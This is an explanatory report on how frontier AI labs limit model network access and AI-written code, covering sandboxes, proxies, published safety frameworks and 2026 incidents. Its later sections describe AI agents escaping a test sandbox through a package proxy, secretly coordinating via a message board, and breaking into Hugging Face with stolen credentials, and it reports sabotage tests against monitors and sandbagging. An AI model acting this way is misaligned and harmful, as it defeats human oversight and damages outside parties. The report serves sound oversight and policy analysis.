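# How frontier AI labs limit their models' network access and their use of AI-written code

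## What containment covers and what kinds of evidence exist

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Besides answering questions, their models can use a browser or a command line to work through a task over many steps, running programs and reading the results. A model working this way is called an agent. Containment means the measures that limit what a model can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists such measures alongside two other safeguards: alignment (making models behave as intended) and monitoring (reviewing their actions to detect and stop unwanted ones).

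To contain a model, a lab must decide which networks the model's programs can connect to, and above all whether they can reach the live internet rather than a stored copy of it. The lab must also decide how much of its own software the model may write, including the software that will train the next model.

### Four settings

Labs run models in training, evaluation, internal deployment and external deployment, and the reasons for giving them network access differ across these settings.

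Much of the training relevant to containment is reinforcement learning (RL). The lab has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A task about current events requires web pages, and a programming task often requires additional software. The adjustment depends only on the score, so if an attempt scores well because of an action on an outside website, training makes that action more likely too.

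An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, run by the lab or an outside body. Some evaluations measure how well a model can break into computers. A lab may switch off the model's safeguards for these tests, because testers learn little about a model's skill if it refuses the task. The models behind several incidents in the summer of 2026 were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A network connection is riskier when these safeguards are off.

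Internal deployment means a lab's own staff use a model for real work, often before any public release. The model is useful because it can access internal code and machines. OpenAI classed internal deployments and its largest RL runs as its highest-risk work because both can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

In external deployment, the users are customers, who often choose the network settings themselves. The vendor's main worry is that a customer's data will leak. GitHub, for example, puts a firewall around its Copilot coding agent to guard against "surprising behavior" from the agent and malicious instructions that someone else slips to it, according to *Customize the agent firewall*.

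### Sandboxes, perimeters and air gaps

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment for running a model's commands, intended to keep their effects inside. The model itself usually runs elsewhere. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes a control program outside the sandbox that receives the model's requests and sends the resulting commands in. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes the same separation in its sandbox manual, *Sandbox Network Isolation*: the sandbox holds no password or key for the model, and only the trusted program outside can contact the model.

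Sandboxes differ in strength. The common, lightweight kind is a container, which isolates a program but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let the program escape. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer with its own operating system, which adds another barrier to escape but uses more memory and runs more slowly. UK AISI recommends containers for getting started and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. It also rates isolation separately on three counts: which tools the model has, how hard it is to escape to the host machine, and what the sandbox can reach over a network. A virtual machine with an open internet connection, for example, can rate well on preventing escape to the host but badly on limiting network access.

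The network perimeter surrounds the sandboxes and separates the lab's machines from everybody else's. An agent that gets out of its sandbox is still inside the perimeter, though it may find machines there with more access than it had. Engineers call outbound traffic across the perimeter "egress". Under a deny-by-default rule, every outbound connection fails unless its destination is on an allowlist, a list of permitted sites. A proxy is an intermediary computer that forwards permitted requests and refuses the rest, and a package proxy does this for sites that distribute software. The strictest arrangement is an air gap, in which the machines have no connection to outside networks and anything that goes in or out has to travel by some other means.

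### One package, four choices

Suppose a model has to repair a Python program in a training task, and the program needs a package, which is ready-made code that other programmers have published. The package isn't in the sandbox at the start. Programmers normally download packages from a public site, the Python Package Index, with a one-line command.

The lab can give the sandbox full internet access. The command and any other download then work, and the lab has nothing to maintain. But the model can also look up a published solution, which makes its score unreliable as a measure of skill, and it can send data anywhere and read text that a stranger has planted. OpenAI describes such a case in *Agent internet access*, a manual page for its Codex coding agent. A user asks Codex to fix a reported bug. The bug report contains a command that appears to reproduce the error, but when Codex runs it,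 the command sends details of the user's latest code change to an attacker's server.

A package proxy restricts which addresses a sandbox can reach. METR's example allowlist has two, the package index and the host that stores the index's files. At METR's strict setting, the proxy allows download requests and blocks most uploads. METR acknowledges that this rule doesn't control what a request's address contains. A model could leak a password by requesting a package with an invented name that spells it out. The allowlist also needs upkeep. METR's proxy matches exact names, so a download from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, fails unless someone has also listed the separate hosts that store its files. Broad lists need less upkeep but give up much of the protection. The ready-made list that OpenAI offers Codex customers has about 70 domains, including google.com and github.com, where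 anyone can open an account and post files. The proxy, which sits between the sandbox and the internet, is also a program with flaws of its own.

With a local copy, the lab downloads packages beforehand and serves them from its own network. Engineers call this store a mirror. Novita AI, a vendor, recommends this for air-gapped environments, partly because the stored packages cannot change without notice. Someone has to choose and update the packages, and a task fails if it needs a version the mirror lacks. If the mirror already holds the files, no request has to leave the lab, but a mirror that fetches missing packages on demand is in effect a proxy. Copying a package also copies any malicious code in it, and because many sandboxes share one mirror, a break-in there has wide effects. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it was removing "potentially vulnerable shared services" from its research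 environment.

Codex uses a method similar to the local copy. It installs packages during a setup phase that has internet access. OpenAI explains that the system then removes any stored passwords, and the agent works offline by default. Web pages can also be stored in advance. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes searches over stored pages for customers with strict data rules, and the company's "offline world" applies the idea to training.

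Finally, the lab can allow no network access at all. In METR's strictest configuration, the sandbox has no network card. The model can use only what the lab put in the sandbox at the start, which rules out many realistic tasks. A lab that trains or tests only this way also learns little about how its model behaves online. Even in this setup, the control program outside the sandbox exchanges commands and files with it, and UK AISI considers it possible that a future agent could attack the program through that exchange.

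### Why code is a containment question

Training and research code is the software a lab uses to train, test and study its models. It includes the program that adjusts a model after each attempt, the graders that score those attempts, and the monitors that search logs for signs of trouble. Engineers keep this software in a shared codebase. When someone proposes a change, colleagues review it and automated checks run. If the change passes, it becomes merged code, which other people's work then depends on.

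A sandbox contains the effects of model-written code only while the code runs inside it. Once the code is merged, it runs on the lab's machines with the lab's permissions, perhaps months later and in the training of a different model. It can cause harm without any ill intent. A bug in a grader can reward a later model for cheating, and a bug in a monitor can hide the cheating from the staff.

Network rules can be code. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes configuring the company's infrastructure through files that automated checks enforce at every change. Anyone who can merge a change to those files may be able to add to the allowlist. At the time, OpenAI guarded against this by requiring several people to approve infrastructure code before it went live. How well that works depends on whether the approvers read the code, which becomes harder as the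 volume of AI-written code grows. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it expects models to "soon drive most security work", in which case models would help build the controls that contain other models.

### Before 2026

These questions predate the present limits. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton, Balaji et al., 2021) described a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the live web, both during training and in use. The model could only send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links. If it had been able to fill in forms, the researchers explained, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and RL would probably have reinforced this behavior if the model had ever happened on it. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low because the model was far too weak to get around its restrictions. For more capable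 models, they wanted a higher burden of proof before allowing web access, "even at train time", and they suggested tripwire tests to catch a model early if it began to exploit such an opening.

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist outside the labs, listed what he called the conventional past wisdom on what to avoid with powerful AI. The first rule was "Don't teach it to code", because coding would let an AI improve itself. The second was "Don't connect it to the internet", because an AI should learn only the minimum it needs to help people and should not learn how to manipulate them. Tegmark added that the industry had already broken every rule on the list. His opinion essay offers no evidence that the rules would have worked, but it shows that concerns about both coding and internet access were public by 2023.

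The labs' own network rules came from a different concern, the theft of company assets. In its June 2024 post OpenAI announced a deny-by-default egress policy for its research supercomputers, with a short allowlist and extra sandboxing for some higher-risk tasks. The post puts model weights first among the assets to protect. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A year later the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had tightened security again. The changes included deny-by-default internet connections on internal systems and air gaps around parts of the infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). They were a response to corporate espionage, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports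 that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a rival model in January 2025 sped them up.

In both years the concern was theft, and neither OpenAI's 2024 post nor these accounts of the newspaper's report describes the lab's own model as something to contain. The older measures still help, because a blocked connection stops a model as well as a thief. But defences against theft concentrate on large, valuable files, and a model can do harm with a few small requests. OpenAI also wrote in 2024 that research sometimes made exceptions vital. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its models broke out of a test environment, OpenAI paused runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Some research runs evidently still had a route to the internet two years after the deny-by-default announcement.

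### What each kind of evidence is worth

Most of what outsiders know about these limits comes from the labs, and it comes in forms that deserve different amounts of trust.

Published commitments are the weakest kind of evidence about what happens on a lab's machines, and the lab can rewrite them. They include frameworks, which set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and lists of goals such as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in which the company commits to preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. Readers can use these documents to hold the lab to its promises later.

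An announcement that a limit is in place is stronger evidence, because it is a claim about the present that could turn out false. It is still a self-report, as are a lab's figures on how much of its code AI writes. In its post of 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "now" requires stronger sandboxes, that it had "started implementing" its stronger security requirements, and that it "aims" to issue alerts within 30 minutes. Only the first of these is a rule in force, and even a rule in force may have gaps in practice. Self-reports are more credible when they are unflattering. For example, OpenAI admitted in the same post that its earlier monitoring had not covered all runs with tools, which it had little reason to invent.

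Tests are even better evidence, because someone has tried to defeat the limit or provoke the behaviour. They show how a safeguard held up against the testers' attempts, given the time and models they had. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that a leading security consultancy had tried to break into its research environment, but it published neither the consultancy's name nor the findings, so outsiders can conclude very little from the test. Tests of a model's behaviour can also miss problems. After its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

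Incident reports are the strongest kind of evidence, but they prove only that a limit failed or was missing at least once. They don't give a failure rate, and a lab with no reports may not have looked for incidents. Anthropic found the three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) by reviewing old transcripts. In those cases, a misconfigured test environment let the models onto the internet. In a separate UK AISI test, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so that incident is little evidence of whether a network barrier would have held.

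For each of these forms, it matters whether anyone outside the lab has checked the account. By early September 2026, OpenAI had published an independent review by METR of its July incident, while ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was still planning one.

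## What the labs' published frameworks say

METR was the first to propose that AI developers publish policies linking a model's capabilities to safeguards. It called them Responsible Scaling Policies, and Anthropic still uses that name for its own. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta has a Frontier AI Framework. OpenAI has both the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy on the most severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European law.

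Neither OpenAI document rules out live internet access during training, evaluation, or internal or external deployment, and neither limits how much of the company's training and research code a model may write. A few passages come close to such restrictions, though some are much more binding than others.

| Passage | Decisive words | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: safeguards against a misaligned model | "Limiting internet access and other tool access" | High capability, chiefly before large-scale internal deployment | Example |
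| Same document: security controls | "network segmentation and controls, workload isolation" | High capability, from development onward | Commitment |
| Same document: change management | "multi-person approval and review" | High capability | Commitment for critical infrastructure, worded as "should" |
| Same document: top threshold | "halt further development" | Critical capability | Commitment, until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
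| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: insider threats | "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | None given | Description of current practice |

### Internet access as one option among several

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of capability, each with two thresholds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of route to such harm. For a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deployment and security controls during development. For a Critical model, it must also have the safeguards in place during development,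 even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI discusses containment under cybersecurity. It warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past "sandboxing or monitoring services", and the company could then lose its means of tracking every other risk. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, before any large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It doesn't attach this requirement to High ratings in the other two categories.

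OpenAI can meet this requirement by establishing "one or more" of five claims:

- The model cannot carry out a harmful task on its own.
- It reliably applies human values.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and monitoring systems would catch it in time.
- The system around it leaves it without the means to do harm.

OpenAI lists limiting internet access as one way to support the last claim, along with limiting the model's access to passwords and files and its ability to store information between sessions. Under this wording, OpenAI could base its case on the model's good behavior and leave the internet connection open. It also says its examples aren't a definitive list of what it will apply to a given launch.

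OpenAI no longer treats the five claims as interchangeable, at least in training. It wrote in the post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and therefore relies heavily on restricting what models can access. The 2025 text contains no such ranking.

The same appendix suggests ways to check that a restriction works. One is red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat it. Another is a "canary evaluation", which tests the model against a simpler, weaker version of the real controls. If the model cannot break the weaker version, OpenAI infers that it cannot break the real controls either. This takes less work and is safer than letting a model attack the real system, but the inference can fail. The real controls may include a flawed component that the weaker version lacks. The model might also underperform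 on purpose, known as sandbagging, which OpenAI lists among the capabilities it wants to study further.

OpenAI's language on security controls is firmer. It writes that it "will require" them for High models, and they include network segmentation, which means dividing an internal network so that a break-in at one point doesn't open up the rest. But the commitment doesn't specify which connections the company must close, and a lab could segment its network thoroughly and still let a sandbox browse the web. The controls also serve mainly to protect models and systems from attackers and disloyal staff, much like the measures OpenAI announced in 2024.

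OpenAI instructs its evaluators to test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best supporting software available, so that the result approximates what a determined attacker could get out of the model. That makes sense as measurement, but beyond its general security controls, the framework has no rule on what the machines testing this least restrained version may connect to, and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began in a test environment.

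### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

The frameworks deal with AI-written code indirectly, through thresholds for models that accelerate AI research. In 2025, OpenAI moved self-improvement out of a broader category called model autonomy and into its own category, because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in capabilities could do severe damage by itself.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI would recognize this by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a jump of one model generation, such as from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. That faster pace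 would have to last for several months.

Both thresholds are hard to apply. The comparison with 2024 gets more speculative every year, because fewer and fewer researchers work without AI and nobody can directly observe what they would achieve without it. OpenAI labels the second sign of Critical a lagging indicator. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would equal fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace, so a halt on this ground would come after much of the acceleration it was meant to prevent. To catch the problem earlier, the company would have to rely on the first sign, and reasonable evaluators could dispute for a long time whether a model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent."

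For models that reach High in self-improvement, OpenAI calls only for the standard security controls. It does not require misalignment safeguards before large internal deployment, as it does for High cyber models. In a separate list of potential responses, OpenAI says it may require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model at High in any category could also carry out a long harmful operation unaided. But a model that reaches High only in self-improvement could write research code across the whole company, and tighter security would be the only certain consequence.

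Under those security controls, every change to systems and infrastructure needs authorization, documentation, testing and approval, and a change to critical infrastructure "should" have more than one person's approval. These rules are the same whether an engineer or a model wrote the change, so they do not limit how much code AI can write.

OpenAI has considered the possibility that reviewers miss a bad change. The framework lists undermining safeguards as a capability for further research, and gives the example of a model that gradually sabotages them "by embedding vulnerabilities in safeguards code". If a High or Critical model shows this ability or tendency, OpenAI's argument for its safeguards has to hold up anyway. The Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers for loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At the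 middle tier, OpenAI gives the example of a model that can insert "subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review". By that description, even approval by several experts would not be enough to establish that the model's code is safe. OpenAI doesn't pair the tier with a specific safeguard, such as keeping the model away from certain parts of the codebase, and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

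A model crosses Anthropic's higher autonomy threshold if it could replace large teams of leading researchers, or greatly accelerate their work, in a field where fast progress could be dangerous. In a model report dated 2 October, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, then its leading model, doesn't reach this threshold. It assessed two smaller models largely by comparison. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, scored 167.93 on Anthropic's combined capability index, compared with 169.12 for Opus 5.5, so Anthropic inferred that it was also below the threshold.

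The same report describes a test more directly relevant to code. Anthropic gave its models a job and a harmful side task, such as planting a hidden way into a computer system, and measured how often they completed the side task without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's small model, almost never succeeded. With the reasoning hidden, it succeeded 6% of the time on one test, and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Haiku often declined to try, which explains part of the difference. The testers asked for the sabotage, so the 49% doesn't measure how often Opus 5.5 would sabotage its work unprompted. The result suggests that a lab relying on monitors to check AI-written code needs to be able to read the model's reasoning.

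Anthropic uses results like these in its Risk Reports to estimate how dangerous its models are. In the August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", saying that recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that it had become routine for the company to give its models enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected "out of hand" a year earlier.

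Google DeepMind tracks the same danger using capability levels for machine-learning research and development. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", the company draws up a response plan and submits it for approval.

So far the public declarations have concerned hacking. OpenAI has rated two models Critical, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, and both ratings are for cybersecurity.

### Who may waive a limit

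At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from several departments reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can decide without the group's participation, and can accept whatever risk remains. The group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course.

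The other two labs' 2025 texts assign the decision to different bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a response plan. The rule names three councils as examples, so Google can choose which one decides. Under Anthropic's 2025 text, which the company has since replaced, high-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

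OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, since the danger would then already exist and OpenAI's own precautions would do less to reduce it. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer". The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only slows one. If two labs each had this clause and each stayed slightly above the other's most recent standard, neither would have to stop at any particular level.

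Anthropic made a larger change in the same direction. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge in earlier versions to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

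The case for the change is that a pause by one lab may achieve little. If Anthropic stops and its rivals don't, a company that may be less careful will build the next dangerous model at about the same time, and Anthropic will have less money and influence with which to improve safety elsewhere. The objection is that the pledge now stops applying when people most need it, because labs are most tempted to cut corners when none of them has a significant lead. Anthropic would also judge its own lead, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Rivals and governments could also plan around the earlier, unconditional pledge, and employees could cite it.

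The strength of the objection depends on whether labs pause when they aren't required to. OpenAI did so in August 2026, when it stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This shows that a lab can choose to accept the delay, but a major incident had occurred the month before, and a lab might not pause without one.

OpenAI has since argued for shared rules on the same competitive grounds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be one of the measures of progress. The proposal does not specify the first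 threshold or how a lab would pass it. It would solve the problem of pausing alone only if the main competitors joined and someone could verify their claims.

### The first model at the Critical threshold

The instruction to "halt further development" applies until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it had specified none. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, singled out these safeguards as something OpenAI had yet to work out. OpenAI expected to "further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level with any model".

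OpenAI had not made the update when it determined, on 7 August 2026, that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. The company described the safeguards in blog posts. On 18 August it wrote that it now required its strictest security for work involving Astra. Some Astra training and evaluation already met the new requirements, and a significant number of other workloads remained on hold until engineers moved them to safer environments.

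Whether this honoured the rule is debatable, because the 2025 wording left a lot open to interpretation. The rule requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but doesn't require them to appear in a new version of the framework. On that reading, work could continue wherever the new requirements were met. But OpenAI wrote those requirements after it had the model, under pressure to resume, and "halt further development" implies more than a partial pause.

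Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI considered the framework, most of it from December 2023, a poor fit for its new systems. The date is misleading, because version 2 of the framework lists twelve sets of changes, including new thresholds and the separate category for self-improvement. OpenAI described its plans more mildly than the headlines did, saying it "will evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) asked whether the next version would make emergency measures permanent requirements.

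On 28 September OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its training practices. On 5 November it gave a few approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which finds security flaws and develops attacks that use them. OpenAI rated the model Critical under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, so the framework's Critical threshold was still in use.

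OpenAI also made its clearest statement on networks in a post. It wrote on 18 November that it believes the responsible approach is to conduct frontier training with "no live internet access", given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security. The post also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The Safety Advisory Group "may" be involved in these decisions, with oversight from the board's committee. A company can change a practice announced in a post more easily than a framework with its own amendment procedure, and OpenAI's stated reasons would allow it to resume training with live internet access if alignment or monitoring improves.

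### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long had to produce them. The developer has to argue that the activity is safe and back each step with evidence, whereas the usual approach is to look for evidence of danger and proceed if none turns up.

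AI labs had used parts of the safety case idea before OpenAI applied it to training itself in September 2026. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a lab continues any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can soon match the rigor of aviation, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody predicted.

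The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the main recommendations.

To align a model, labs should avoid rewarding it for cheating. They should clean up training tasks, using both AI agents and manual review, and adjust graders to deduct points for attempts to hack the test environment. They should also track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set levels of this awareness that would block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning. If a grader could mark the reasoning down, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat, and monitors would miss the problem.

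For containment, OpenAI recommends securing the sandboxes, the research infrastructure around them and the network perimeter, then having models attack all three to find gaps. The attackers would be checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so they would stay about as capable as the model being contained. Because this means deliberately having a capable model attempt an escape, OpenAI wants a safety analysis beforehand. The tests should include every service the model could touch during training, such as a cache of saved web pages.

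OpenAI recommends a live monitoring system that catches most misaligned actions, even if it also raises false alarms. A serious alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. Records of agents' actions should go into write-once storage, which no one can edit afterwards, so that an agent cannot hide what it did.

The guidelines are recommendations, and OpenAI invited comments on them. They cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. The Hugging Face incident arose during testing, so a lab could follow the guidelines fully in training and still repeat it, unless it used the same barriers for its evaluations. The guidelines set no limit on AI-written code, and they add to models' work by assigning agents to help clean up the data that will train other models. Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases as a process.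 It was describing a practice rather than an aspiration, but readers cannot judge the quality of a safety case without seeing it.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both involve published documents. OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to address both, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own policy. TensorFeed, a news site, reports that Anthropic made the same split in December 2025, with a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian act and the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary document. TensorFeed found no separate compliance document from Google DeepMind. One argument for the split is that a company cannot quietly withdraw what it has published to satisfy a law.

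OpenAI's legal document has a lower bar for harm than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits to publishing changes to the document within 30 days, with its reasons for any material update. For models under the European rules, it will decide at least every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs an update, and will update it if a serious incident or wider use materially undermines the earlier assessment. The company also has a procedure for reporting incidents to the authorities within legal deadlines. The Preparedness Framework calls for a review at least once a year and sets no deadline for publishing the result.

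Internal use gets much less attention. OpenAI applies the legal document's risk assessment to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. A model that only employees use can therefore fall outside the assessment. For the models it assesses, OpenAI documents why the remaining risk is acceptable before approving continued development or internal use. It does not promise in the document to publish a list of what internal models can access or what code they write.

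The document mentions networks in a sentence on sandboxing and "restricted egress by default". The sentence appears under insider threats, in a list of measures that protect critical assets such as model weights, next to background checks and staff training. OpenAI wrote it in the present tense, as a description of how it already ran its models, less than two months before the Hugging Face incident. The incident doesn't strictly contradict the sentence, because "restricted" doesn't mean closed, a default allows exceptions, and a restriction can fail. But a regulator who read the sentence in June would not have learned which runs had an exception or how well the restriction worked.

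New York has since added the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it in September 2026.

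## What incident reports show about network limits

Between April and October 2026, AI agents repeatedly reached or probed outside computers that they had no permission to use. The reports on these cases show how network limits work in practice with capable models, which frameworks and announcements cannot show. The failures were quite different. In some cases, testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model misused it. In others, everyone involved believed the connection was closed when it was open. In a few, the limit worked as designed until the model found a way past it.

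| Case | Intended limit | What the agents reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research runs with web access, 13 and 26 May | Web access through a controlled cache | Hugging Face, using other people's exposed credentials | OpenAI, which reported it in August |
| Anthropic, hacking tests with a contractor, from April | No internet | Systems of three organizations | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case |
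| OpenAI, hacking tests, July | Package installation only | Hugging Face's production servers, then OpenAI's own research cluster | Hugging Face, about two days into the break-in; OpenAI, eleven days after the agents got out |
| OpenAI, training run, 20 September | Filtered address lookups | An outside chatbot | OpenAI, within days |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass a task, the model must break into the target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. About 95% of the agents later involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous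 hacking work.

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated, with one permitted connection. The sandboxes had no direct route to the internet and could use this connection only to install software packages, through a proxy service that OpenAI hosted inside its research environment. Their isolation therefore depended on the security of that service.

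According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble began in the spring. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The task was impossible without internet access, which the agent didn't have. After a long search for alternatives, it tried to get out through the package service and failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents didn't need a security flaw to do this, because the shared password OpenAI had given them to install packages also let them leave files for each other.

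By 26 May, some agents had used the package service to reach the open internet. An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access at about that time. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not see the significance of what the team had found in early July.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service to leave messages for one another and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

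This may be the most important entry in the timeline, because the monitoring caught a real breach two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the people who investigated roughly understood what was happening. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One plausible explanation is that a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so an engineer on call could easily mistake an alarming log for a normal one.

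The run continued until the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package service late on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs of a full compromise on 5 July and took the service offline. They brought up a rebuilt copy early on 6 July, with the shared password removed and the known vulnerability fixed. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, just under two days after the repair, an agent reached a public website.

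This time, the agents exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in the package service. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the package service, which it was permitted to connect to.

OpenAI brought in outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. Their joint account for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a new message board in the package service between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About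 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some perhaps only briefly.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Over the next three days the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production workers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for other internal systems, including the company's messaging platform.

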